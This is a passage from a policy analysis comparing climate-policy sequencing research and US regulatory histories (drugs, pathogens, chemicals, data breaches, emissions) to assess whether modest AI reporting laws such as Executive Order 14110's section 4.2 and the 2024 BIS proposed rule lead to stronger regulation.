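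*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence in two experiments that seeing lifestyle changes reduces support for government policies. In the first, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students rated ten climate measures. Some saw eight lifestyle changes and two government policies, some saw the reverse, and the rest saw five of each. The second experiment, with 624 members of the Australian public, was designed to make the effect as likely as possible to appear. One group saw only lifestyle changes and another only government policies, and every measure concerned energy. Participants supported strong government policies whichever list they saw.

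This result weakens the claim that merely hearing about small solutions reduces support for large ones. It is weaker evidence about laws, because the small solutions were changes in personal behaviour and nobody had to decide whether to adopt them. In the nudge experiments, by contrast, people considered two government policies for the same problem and could avoid the expensive one.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber found in *Moderating spillover* that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and only when the policy was framed as imposing costs on individuals rather than on industry. As Ghasemi and colleagues describe the study, such thinking increased support when people reflected on how their past actions fitted their values. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends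 presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

The direct costs of strict AI rules would fall mainly on developers. Voters might still expect higher prices or slower access to new products, but they would have less reason than carbon taxpayers to welcome a cheaper substitute. The climate results therefore probably overstate how much an AI reporting law would reduce public support for stronger measures.

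Unlike voters, legislators can lose the goodwill of companies and colleagues by supporting a strict law, and they risk very little by supporting a reporting law. If the effect occurs because people want to avoid a painful choice, it may be stronger among legislators than among voters.

### Policy sequencing

Research on policy sequencing gives more support to the capacity argument. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a blog post by one of the researchers who developed the approach, defines sequencing as choosing today's policies to overcome the barriers to stricter ones. In climate policy, the first barrier is that strict laws threaten powerful companies before any strong group stands to gain from them. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) therefore recommends that the first policies build new interest groups or win over existing ones.

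Meckling, Sterner and Wagner developed this idea in 2017, and so did Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, who drew their examples from Germany and California. A typical sequence runs as follows:

1. A government subsidises renewable energy.
2. Clean technology companies grow, and their products become cheaper.
3. These companies press for stricter climate policy, which is now also less expensive for everyone else.
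4. Legislators introduce a carbon price or raise an existing one.

A sequence of policies can also begin with regulation. The Potsdam Institute's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* suggests that Germany close some coal plants first and raise its carbon price in the following decade, so that the closures have a lasting effect on total emissions. Because the early measure is incomplete without the later one, the government has a reason to return to the subject.

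The evidence used to consist mostly of case studies. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. But governments may start with what is easiest, so the order in which they adopt policies cannot show that the early ones made the later ones possible, or that carbon pricing would have come later without them.

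Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, looked for the effect by surveying 1,511 Swiss voters around a June 2021 referendum on a stricter climate law. Each respondent rated four pairs of policy packages on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly varied the packages' emissions targets, their carbon taxes on fuel, heating, food and flights, and how the revenue would be used. They also asked respondents whether existing rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them.

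Voters who reported no influence rated packages with no petrol tax at 3.04 on average and packages with the highest tax at 2.66. Among voters who reported some influence, the average rating fell only from 3.16 to 3.09. The association between earlier rewards and support for carbon pricing was strongest on the political right. Support for a petrol tax also fell less in areas with many electric car charging stations, although the stations made no difference to support for carbon pricing in general.

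These results fit the sequencing theory, but Montfort and colleagues say readers should treat them as correlations, because the experiment randomised the new taxes but not people's experience of earlier policies. Someone who already cares about the climate may both notice past subsidies and accept a new tax. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole association, because they would then expect it to be strongest on the left.

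The votes themselves were less encouraging. Switzerland had subsidised renewable energy for more than a decade, but 51.6% of voters still rejected the stricter law, which would have raised costs, in 2021. That defeat led the government to return to subsidies with a milder climate law, which 59.1% approved in 2023.

Unlike a reporting duty, subsidies also create companies that profit from stricter policy. An AI law could do the same if it required developers to hire independent auditors or testing companies. These firms would have a financial interest in wider coverage and more demanding tests, though probably little interest in rules that stopped development altogether.

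### What a test on AI policy would need

Opinion polls in which everybody answers the same question about how strict AI rules should be may show wide support for licensing or a ban, but they cannot show whether a reporting law would reduce that support. People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. In the first nudge experiment, support for the same carbon tax differed by 15 points depending on whether people could also choose something easier. A poll about a strict AI law alone may therefore overstate the support it would have if a modest law were also an option.

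A direct test would randomly assign people to different versions of a decision. One group would choose whether to require licences for the most capable models. A second group could also choose a reporting duty, and a third would learn that a reporting duty was already in force. The third group matters most, because the lock-in argument is about laws that have already passed. Researchers could tell some people in that group that the reports had revealed dangerous capabilities, to test whether a modest law can increase support for a stronger one.

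Even a good experiment of this kind would measure citizens' attitudes in one sitting, and those attitudes may not last. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti (2023) showed Americans short videos that explained a carbon tax or corrected mistaken beliefs about how much other people supported climate action. Support rose, but the gain faded after several months. A loss of support after a modest measure might also fade. The recovery would come too late, however, if legislators had already dropped a stronger clause and, in Kingdon's terms, the policy window had closed.

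The lock-in argument is also mostly about people these studies did not observe. The policy school alumni come closest, since 54% of them had held jobs that influenced public policy, and the effect appeared among these respondents too. But they answered a hypothetical question alone, without lobbyists, party leaders or a crowded legislative calendar. Hagmann and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot know whether real lawmaking would limit the effect. It could equally increase the effect, because a company that prefers the modest law can campaign for it as a replacement for the strict one.

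Survey experiments cannot show whether reading reports makes an agency more competent, or whether companies that have paid to comply with one set of rules resist the next. These effects would take years to appear, and to study them researchers would have to follow actual laws and the agencies that enforce them.

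## First laws in other fields: drugs, pathogens, chemicals, emissions and data breaches

US authorities have enforced modest first laws in several fields for long enough to see how they developed. Five began with labels, lists or notices. Congress replaced one with a requirement that companies get approval before selling a product, and left another almost unchanged for 40 years.

### Drugs: from labels to approval

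Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 after journalists had spent years exposing dangerous foods and medicines. The FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's own history, names Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing industry, *The Jungle*, as the final impetus for the law. The act banned interstate trade in "adulterated" and "misbranded" products. FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981) describes a six-page law that let the government take illegal products to court but gave manufacturers few positive instructions. Companies didn't have to test a drug or ask permission to sell it. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected to rely mostly on persuasion. According to Junod's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), he thought offenders would mend their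 ways once his chemists explained the violations to them.

The law still created capacity. The FDA notes that some observers dismissed it as a mere labelling law, although it brought the agency's predecessor, the Bureau of Chemistry, into factories. By 1937 the FDA had a field force of 239 inspectors and chemists.

These officials often could not meet the legal standard. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law a year later to ban such claims, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. A seller who seemed to believe in a worthless remedy could therefore keep selling it. By the early 1930s the FDA had assembled an exhibit of dangerous or useless products that the law allowed. The FDA's *Part II* lists among them a false cure for diabetes, a radium tonic that killed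 its users slowly, and an eyelash dye that permanently blinded at least one woman. The agency used what it had learned under a weak law to argue for a stronger one, as the capacity argument predicts. But the replacement bill spent five years in Congress without passing.

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against bacterial infections. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

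Almost the whole FDA field force went looking for the drug. Inspectors went through thousands of order slips, questioned Massengill's 200 salesmen and followed local gossip to patients whom doctors had not mentioned. They and their helpers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. They could legally seize the drug because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery. The 1906 law had produced an agency that could find the poison but had almost no power to remove it.

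President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. A manufacturer now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The act also authorised factory inspections and let the agency seek court injunctions. Ballentine reports that the section on new drugs was added in response to the tragedy, so the deaths strengthened the bill as well as sped its passage. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, this section turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones.

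The new power was weak because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, as the agency explains in *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. When the Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Oldham Kelsey distrusted its safety data and kept asking for more. The company withdrew its application after doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects, Global Health NOW reports. Even so, the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that some 20,000 Americans had already taken the drug in unregulated clinical trials, and it puts the number of birth defects worldwide at more than ten thousand.

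Congress already had a bill this time too. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and after the thalidomide news he added provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed the amendments unanimously in October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA had actively approved it. They also had to record adverse events and report them promptly.

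Drug companies acquired a general duty to report adverse events 24 years after they first needed clearance to sell. This order matters for AI because the history shows a weak labelling law giving way to a strong approval system, not a reporting duty growing into one.

### Pathogens: from transfers to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the false information in his order. The next year, in a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, Congress required the Department of Health and Human Services to list the viruses, bacteria and toxins that posed a severe threat and to regulate their transfer.

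Under the resulting rules, which took effect in 1997, a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving a listed agent. The sender and the recipient also had to document each shipment. These requirements responded directly to what Harris had done. But a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register, so the government had no complete list of who held which agents.

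In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had to find out for themselves which laboratories held the strain. Within weeks Congress made it a crime to possess biological agents such as anthrax without a peaceful purpose, and barred certain people from having them at all. In June 2002 it extended the registration requirement, which had covered transfers, to possession and use. The new law also required security measures and Justice Department checks on everyone with access, and gave the Department of Agriculture a parallel programme for animal and plant diseases.

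This is the most favourable of the five cases for the capacity argument. The stronger law came six years after the first. The CDC already had a list of agents, a registration procedure and staff who knew the laboratories, and the stronger law added to all of them. This kind of gradual change is called layering. The 2002 law also addressed a catastrophic risk, since Congress was worried about attacks far larger than the one that had happened.

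The link between the gap in the first law and the attack is weaker. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory. He had legitimate access, so requiring his employer to register would probably not have stopped him. Some later failures also fell outside the stronger law's definitions. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army facility in Utah had for years sent live anthrax to well over a hundred laboratories. The facility believed it had killed the spores, and the rules did not cover dead ones.

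### Chemicals: an inventory and 40 years of waiting

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more authority on paper than the first drug or pathogen laws gave their agencies. The EPA had to compile an inventory of chemicals in commercial use, and anyone who wanted to make an unlisted chemical had to notify the agency 90 days in advance. The agency could also require tests and could restrict or ban a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk".

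The EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 chemicals in use but contained very little information about which were harmful. Companies could keep making these chemicals without any review. To require tests on one of them, the EPA first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. The agency often lacked that evidence because nobody had done the tests. In the first three decades, it required testing of fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

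Asbestos tested the EPA's power to ban chemicals. The agency spent ten years on the evidence and in 1989 ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The statute required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk, which the court read to mean that the EPA had to assess the costs and benefits of milder options before choosing a ban. The court found the EPA's assessment inadequate, even for a known carcinogen. The agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under this power for the next 25 years.

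The lock-in argument fits this case well. Because Congress already had a law on toxic chemicals, the subject looked settled, and companies had little reason to support a change. Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced the first of several reform bills in 2005, and none passed in his lifetime. However, the obstacle to banning asbestos was a clause about burden in a law that already allowed bans. A weaker law that set up only the inventory would have avoided the court's ruling, but it would not have let the EPA ban asbestos either.

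No single disaster prompted the 2016 reform. States had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, the European Union had adopted a stricter system, and consumers and retailers had lost confidence in the federal one. The chemical industry came to prefer a stronger EPA to many different state laws. The act removed the "least burdensome" clause, set deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals and made it easier to order tests. In exchange, companies got broader preemption, so EPA decisions override state restrictions more often. The EPA could then use its inventory as a starting point. It asked companies which chemicals they still made or imported, and found in 2019 that fewer than half of some 86,000 entries were in active use. In March 2024 it banned the last form of asbestos still being imported, more than 32 years after the court's decision.

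### Data breaches: a law that spread

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California payroll database with details of about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. Officials took weeks to discover the intrusion and longer to tell the victims. That September, California passed a breach notification law requiring businesses and state agencies that lost unencrypted personal data to tell affected Californians without unreasonable delay. The law applied when the data included a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number or the details needed to use a financial account.

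In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians, as state law required, that criminals had bought their records. It had no legal duty to notify people in other states, but it told more than 100,000 of them after their attorneys general protested. Legislators could now see how the Californian law helped residents, and by the end of 2006 more than 30 states had a similar one. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018.

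Most of these laws modeled their definition of personal data on California's, which is the second step of the lock-in argument. But California later added medical data and then passwords for online accounts, and other states added biometric data such as fingerprints. Legislators could widen the definition by adding an item to a list, and each addition followed a kind of theft already familiar to voters.

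California's data breach law at first built hardly any state capacity, because companies wrote to the victims and no authority received a copy. From 2012, companies also had to send the state attorney general a sample of any notice that went to more than 500 Californians. Four years later, Attorney General Kamala Harris used these notices to show which failures caused most breaches. She named 20 security controls as the minimum required by the state's separate duty of reasonable security. This was a modest form of conversion, in which officials used information meant for victims to say what companies should have done beforehand. It happened only after legislators required companies to report to the state as well.

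Congress has passed breach notification rules for particular sectors, such as health care, but never a general law, although members have proposed one repeatedly since 2003. Many companies want a single national standard, while state attorneys general and consumer groups object to a federal law that would override stricter state ones. The success of the state laws makes a federal law more attractive to companies and less urgent for everybody else. We don't know whether Congress would have done more without the state laws, but for two decades they have set minimum requirements that legislators could strengthen.

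### Greenhouse gas emissions: a reporting duty under attack

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is the closest of the five to an AI reporting law. In the appropriations act for 2008, Congress told the EPA to write a rule requiring companies to report their emissions "in all sectors of the economy". The EPA issued the rule in October 2009. It required reports from fossil fuel suppliers and from most facilities that emitted at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, but it set no limit on emissions. According to the EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), the rule eventually covered 47 source categories, and about 8,200 facilities and suppliers now report each year.

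For more than a decade the programme developed much as the capacity argument would predict. EPA staff analysed the reports when they wrote emission standards for oil and gas facilities and for landfills in 2016, and for power plants in 2024. The Treasury referred to the programme in its rules for tax credits. In 2022, 13 years after the first rule, Congress ordered the EPA to charge oil and gas companies for methane emissions above certain limits, and to calculate those emissions from the reports.

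In July 2025, however, Congress postponed the methane charge until 2034. In September the EPA proposed to end reporting for every category except most of the oil and gas industry, and to suspend it there until 2034. It estimated that this would save companies $303 million a year. Oil and gas reporting, which has the firmest legal basis of any part of the programme, accounts for $256 million of that.

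The programme has a basis in statute, but three different provisions support it, and they have not protected it equally.

- **The appropriations act of 2008** told the EPA to publish a rule. The agency now argues that it has done so, and that the act never required it to keep collecting reports.
- **Section 114 of the Clean Air Act** is a general information-gathering power. It says that the EPA "may" demand information in order to carry out the act. The agency proposes to conclude that most of the reports serve no such purpose or, failing that, that it no longer chooses to ask for them.
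- **Section 136**, added in 2022, requires reports from most of the oil and gas industry for the methane charge. The EPA accepts that it cannot abolish this duty. But Congress postponed the charge, and the agency reads the postponement as allowing it to suspend the reports.

The second provision is weak because the EPA chose in 2009 to rely on its general power, saying it could have issued the rule without any instruction from Congress. This left the agency free to decide what to collect and for how long. Sixteen years later, different officials cited the same choice as evidence that Congress had never required the programme to continue. A broad power is easier to convert to new purposes, as theories of gradual change suggest, but it is also easier to stop using.

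The EPA also argues that it does not need to collect this information now for later use. It says that it has not used most of the reports to carry out the Clean Air Act since 2011, and that it could send companies a targeted request if it ever needed their data. Such a request would not recover the missing years of data, and it would reach only the companies that officials already had in mind. Still, if an agency stores reports for an emergency without using them, its opponents can cite this as evidence that nobody needs them. A statute could reduce this risk by naming trend monitoring as a purpose in itself.

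Funding restrictions can also undo a reporting duty. The 2009 rule also covered manure handling on large farms, but Congress barred the EPA from spending money to collect those reports, and the agency never received one.

By November 2026 the EPA had still not finalised its proposal. It had first moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, by which time it expected to have ended the requirement (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). In October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, because it had more than 50,000 comments to consider and its electronic reporting system was not ready (National Law Review, *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, 2026). Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October. State capacity can shrink well before a law is repealed. The legal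 duty to report remains, but the EPA has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025 and has reorganised the office that runs the programme.

The reporting duty has so far outlasted stricter rules, including some that officials wrote with its help. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (National Law Review, *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks*, 2026). In September it repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants, and it now proposes to repeal the rest, according to an EPA (2026) fact sheet.

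Part of the explanation is that companies want to keep the reporting program. According to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), businesses told the EPA that the reports help them comply with foreign laws and show that their products are relatively clean. A Republican senator from North Dakota joined a Democrat in asking the agency to withdraw the proposal, partly because of investments in carbon capture. This policy feedback worked because the EPA published data that companies could show to customers and tax authorities.

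At least nine state programmes also draw on the federal rule. Those that refer to whatever version is current, as New Jersey's does for gas utilities, could become unworkable if the EPA repeals it. California copied specific dated versions, so its programme would be unaffected. When the federal reporting system was not ready in October, Colorado made its own forms and kept its deadline. Washington State went further and removed the reporting threshold for electric power companies, starting with 2027 emissions.

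The statutes have partly protected the programme by forcing the EPA to publish its reasons, take comments and prepare to defend itself in court, which has taken more than a year. An executive order has no such protection, as the revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 showed. But the statutes have not guaranteed that the agency keeps the people and software it needs, and even the most specific duty lasted only three years before Congress postponed the charge behind it.

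### What the five cases share

Mass casualties are a real possibility in only some of these fields, so the third column of the table shows whether officials used each field's first law against that field's most serious harm.

| First law | Did it survive? | Did officials use it against the gravest harm? | Did legislators strengthen it? | Did it displace something stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
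| Drugs, 1906 | Yes, until Congress replaced it | Partly: inspectors recovered the elixir on a technicality | Yes, in 1938 and 1962 | No clear sign |
| Pathogens, 1996 | Yes | Little before the 2001 attack | Yes, in 2002 | No clear sign |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Yes | Rarely: a court overturned the asbestos ban | Yes, in 2016 | Possibly, for decades |
| Data breaches, California 2002 | Yes | Partly: notices informed security standards | Yes, by states but not Congress | Unclear at federal level |
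| Emissions, 2009 | So far | Yes, in some industries, with most power plant rules since repealed | Yes, in 2022, then postponed | No clear sign |

All five laws survived for at least six years, and legislators eventually strengthened every one. That counts against a strict version of the lock-in argument, in which the first law permanently fixes the later ones. But the wait ranged from six years to 40, and a 40-year delay would be as bad as permanent lock-in for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

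The evidence in the last column is the weakest. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. The reporting rule came out that year, but Congress was arguing about the cost of the cap, so the rule probably didn't cause the bill to fail. Chemicals are the only case in which an existing law plausibly held back a better one, and even without the first law, companies might still have blocked a stronger one in the 1980s.

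Disasters mainly explain how quickly Congress acted. It passed laws about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths, about eight months after the anthrax letters and within a few months of the thalidomide news. Chemical reform, which had no comparable shock, came a quarter of a century after the court ruling. Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes politicians to regulate. The narrative leaves out that, in both drug cases, a bill was already before Congress. The disaster helped it pass and changed what it contained.

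Existing agencies help explain what the later laws contained. The FDA's exhibit documented the gaps in the 1906 law, and its lawyers drafted part of the 1962 amendments. The 2002 law extended the CDC's existing registration system. But having an agency is not enough, since the EPA had an office for toxic chemicals throughout the years when very little happened.

The office could not meet its legal standard of proof. Kelsey needed only to find that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, so the burden of proof was on the company. The EPA, by contrast, had to prove that asbestos was dangerous and that no milder rule would be adequate. The 1912 amendment on medicines had the same flaw, because prosecutors had to prove the seller's intent. A reporting law is easier to enforce, since officials need to show only that a company failed to send a report. The difficulty comes with the next law,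 when the agency needs authority to act on the reports it receives.

### What differs between them

California's 2002 data breach law informed the public, the pathogen rules informed an agency, and the 1906 act sent inspectors into factories. The laws that gave officials direct contact with the industry did more for later regulation than California's notices did before 2012. This fits the expectation that reports to an agency build more capacity than published documents do.

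Companies' incentives to accept more regulation also differed across these fields. In 1913, food manufacturers asked Congress for uniform labels of weight and measure because they were alarmed by the growing variety of state laws. Chemical companies did much the same a century later. In both cases, differing state laws made industry willing to accept stricter federal rules in exchange for uniformity. That bargain has failed for data breaches, where state rules are similar enough for companies to tolerate. If states copy a single template for AI, they may remove one of the pressures that could lead Congress to pass a stronger law.

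Some harms are easier to trace to a cause than others. The cause is obvious when a child is poisoned or someone opens a letter full of spores, but cancer from an industrial chemical may appear decades after exposure. If an AI system helped someone carry out an attack, investigators might be unsure how much it had contributed, and a dispute over this could last until legislators were no longer ready to act.

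### The missing cases and the risk without a second try

Five well-known histories are a biased sample. People remember the 1906 act because of what followed it, and historians write less about first laws that led nowhere. A fair test would list every reporting or registration law that Congress passed in some period and count how many grew. Without such a list, the growth of all five laws is very weak evidence that the next one will grow.

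The emissions programme offers a rough substitute because it began collecting reports from many industries under one rule, and those industries weren't chosen according to whether regulation followed. Out of 47 source categories, the EPA names only three areas in which the data informed new standards, and says it has set no standards for most of the others. The EPA was trying to end the programme when it wrote this, so it had a reason to play down the programme's usefulness. But even if the true number were two or three times higher, most of the reporting would not have led to regulation.

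Timing is a more serious problem. Legislators strengthened the drug and pathogen laws after people had died. With a risk that could kill a large part of humanity, they may not get that chance, so a law that becomes adequate only after the first catastrophe has failed. Disasters were also the main reason these laws grew quickly, so the argument that modest laws build capacity loses its most reliable mechanism for catastrophic risks, where it matters most.

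A limited accident, or one in another country, can be enough to prompt a stronger law if legislators see it as a warning of something worse. The anthrax letters killed five people, and Congress responded with rules against attacks that could kill many thousands. Thalidomide did most of its damage outside the United States, yet Congress changed American law. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is even more encouraging, because she kept it off the market with a power that Congress had created in response to a quite different poison. But she had the authority to block a drug, which Congress had granted only after more than 100 deaths.

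## The reporting requirements of Executive Order 14110 and their revocation

The first US reporting duty for frontier AI lasted less than 15 months. It came from a presidential order, unlike the first laws on drugs, pathogens, chemicals, data breaches and emissions, which legislatures passed. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

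Unlike most of those laws, the order addressed catastrophic risk from the start, so officials didn't have to adapt a record of everyday harms to a new purpose. The capacity argument required only that the reporting duty last and that someone use the information.

### What section 4.2 required

The order was more than 100 pages long and also dealt with subjects such as discrimination and jobs. Section 4.2 contained the reporting duties and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

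The first group was companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

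The companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. But section 4.2 did not require them to run such tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report.

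The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order set provisional thresholds for both groups. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed some changes in September 2024.

| Subject of the report | Threshold in the order | Threshold in the proposed rule |
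|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | None: BIS planned a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second |

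A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Training runs take longer in practice because they never use a cluster's full theoretical speed. Even so, the cluster reports would have shown officials which facilities could produce a covered model within weeks.

The Commerce Department could update all these numbers after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of adjustable definition.

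Section 4.2 also required the department to propose a rule under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden relied on separate emergency powers over international commerce for that part.

### The Defense Production Act

A president can't impose reporting duties on private companies without authority from Congress. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain goods it needed for defence. Section 705 lets the president demand information, require reports and inspect records as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. The section expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

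BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries. It had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). Critics of the order objected to the subject of the new reports and to collecting them indefinitely.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the Defense Production Act is meant to keep essential goods available, and that collecting information on AI's possible harms has little to do with that purpose. Mehra applies the same standard to other uses of the act, criticising Trump for using it to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden for using it to speed up baby formula production.

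Bullock replies that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" several times, and that it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act does not limit BIS to a single survey, and presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes unrelated to weapons production. One used it to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

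Bullock's reading of the text is better. Most of Mehra's historical examples concern the powers to direct production and contracts, but Congress granted a separate and very broad power to collect information. The information still has to serve the purposes of the act, so BIS had to justify its questions in terms of defence supply. For instance, it wrote that it needed safety test results partly to know whether military suppliers could rely on the models. A statute written for AI would not have required this justification. No court ruled on the dispute.

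The Defense Production Act is also temporary, and in 2024 it was due to expire in 2025. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in its *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024), urged Congress to use the expiry to restrict the act to defence. Opponents could therefore attack the legal basis of the reports without passing a law about AI.

### One survey in January 2024

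BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report safety test results, and that developers "now must share this information". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

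Both statements suggest a continuing duty, but Bullock describes a one-off survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that, under BIS regulations at the time, nobody had to report anything until BIS sent out a survey. So a company that began planning a new model in March 2024 would not automatically have had to tell the government.

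BIS wrote in September that its survey had collected information on the subjects listed in section 4.2, but it did not name or count the companies that responded, or describe what they had reported.

Some later accounts confuse the survey with the proposed rule. Winter and Bullock write that the government used to collect information on frontier models "pursuant to a proposed rule". A proposed rule creates no duty, so any compulsory reports must have come from the survey. This matters to the capacity argument because a single survey may teach officials which questions to ask and how to handle secret answers, but they need repeated reports to see how quickly dangerous abilities are developing.

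### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have worked as follows:

1. Four times a year, anyone in the United States who was above a threshold, or planned to cross one within six months, would notify BIS by email.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
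4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this every quarter. It could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The six-month forecast would have given officials notice of a training run before it started. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a report only after a serious incident. Because the amount of computation alone triggered the notification, BIS also wouldn't have had to show that a model was dangerous before asking about it, an advantage the EPA lacked with existing chemicals.

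The questions had to cover the subjects in the order, but BIS could add others, so it could have asked about a newly discovered danger without writing another rule. Companies that refused to answer risked civil and criminal penalties. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy harmed the national defence.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or nearly all models then in use fell below the computation threshold. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months, but that covers only the first step. Divided among five companies, the BIS estimate comes to 1,000 hours each, or roughly half of one employee's working year. This is still a small cost for a company that can afford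 to train a model above the computation threshold.

### What the commenters wanted

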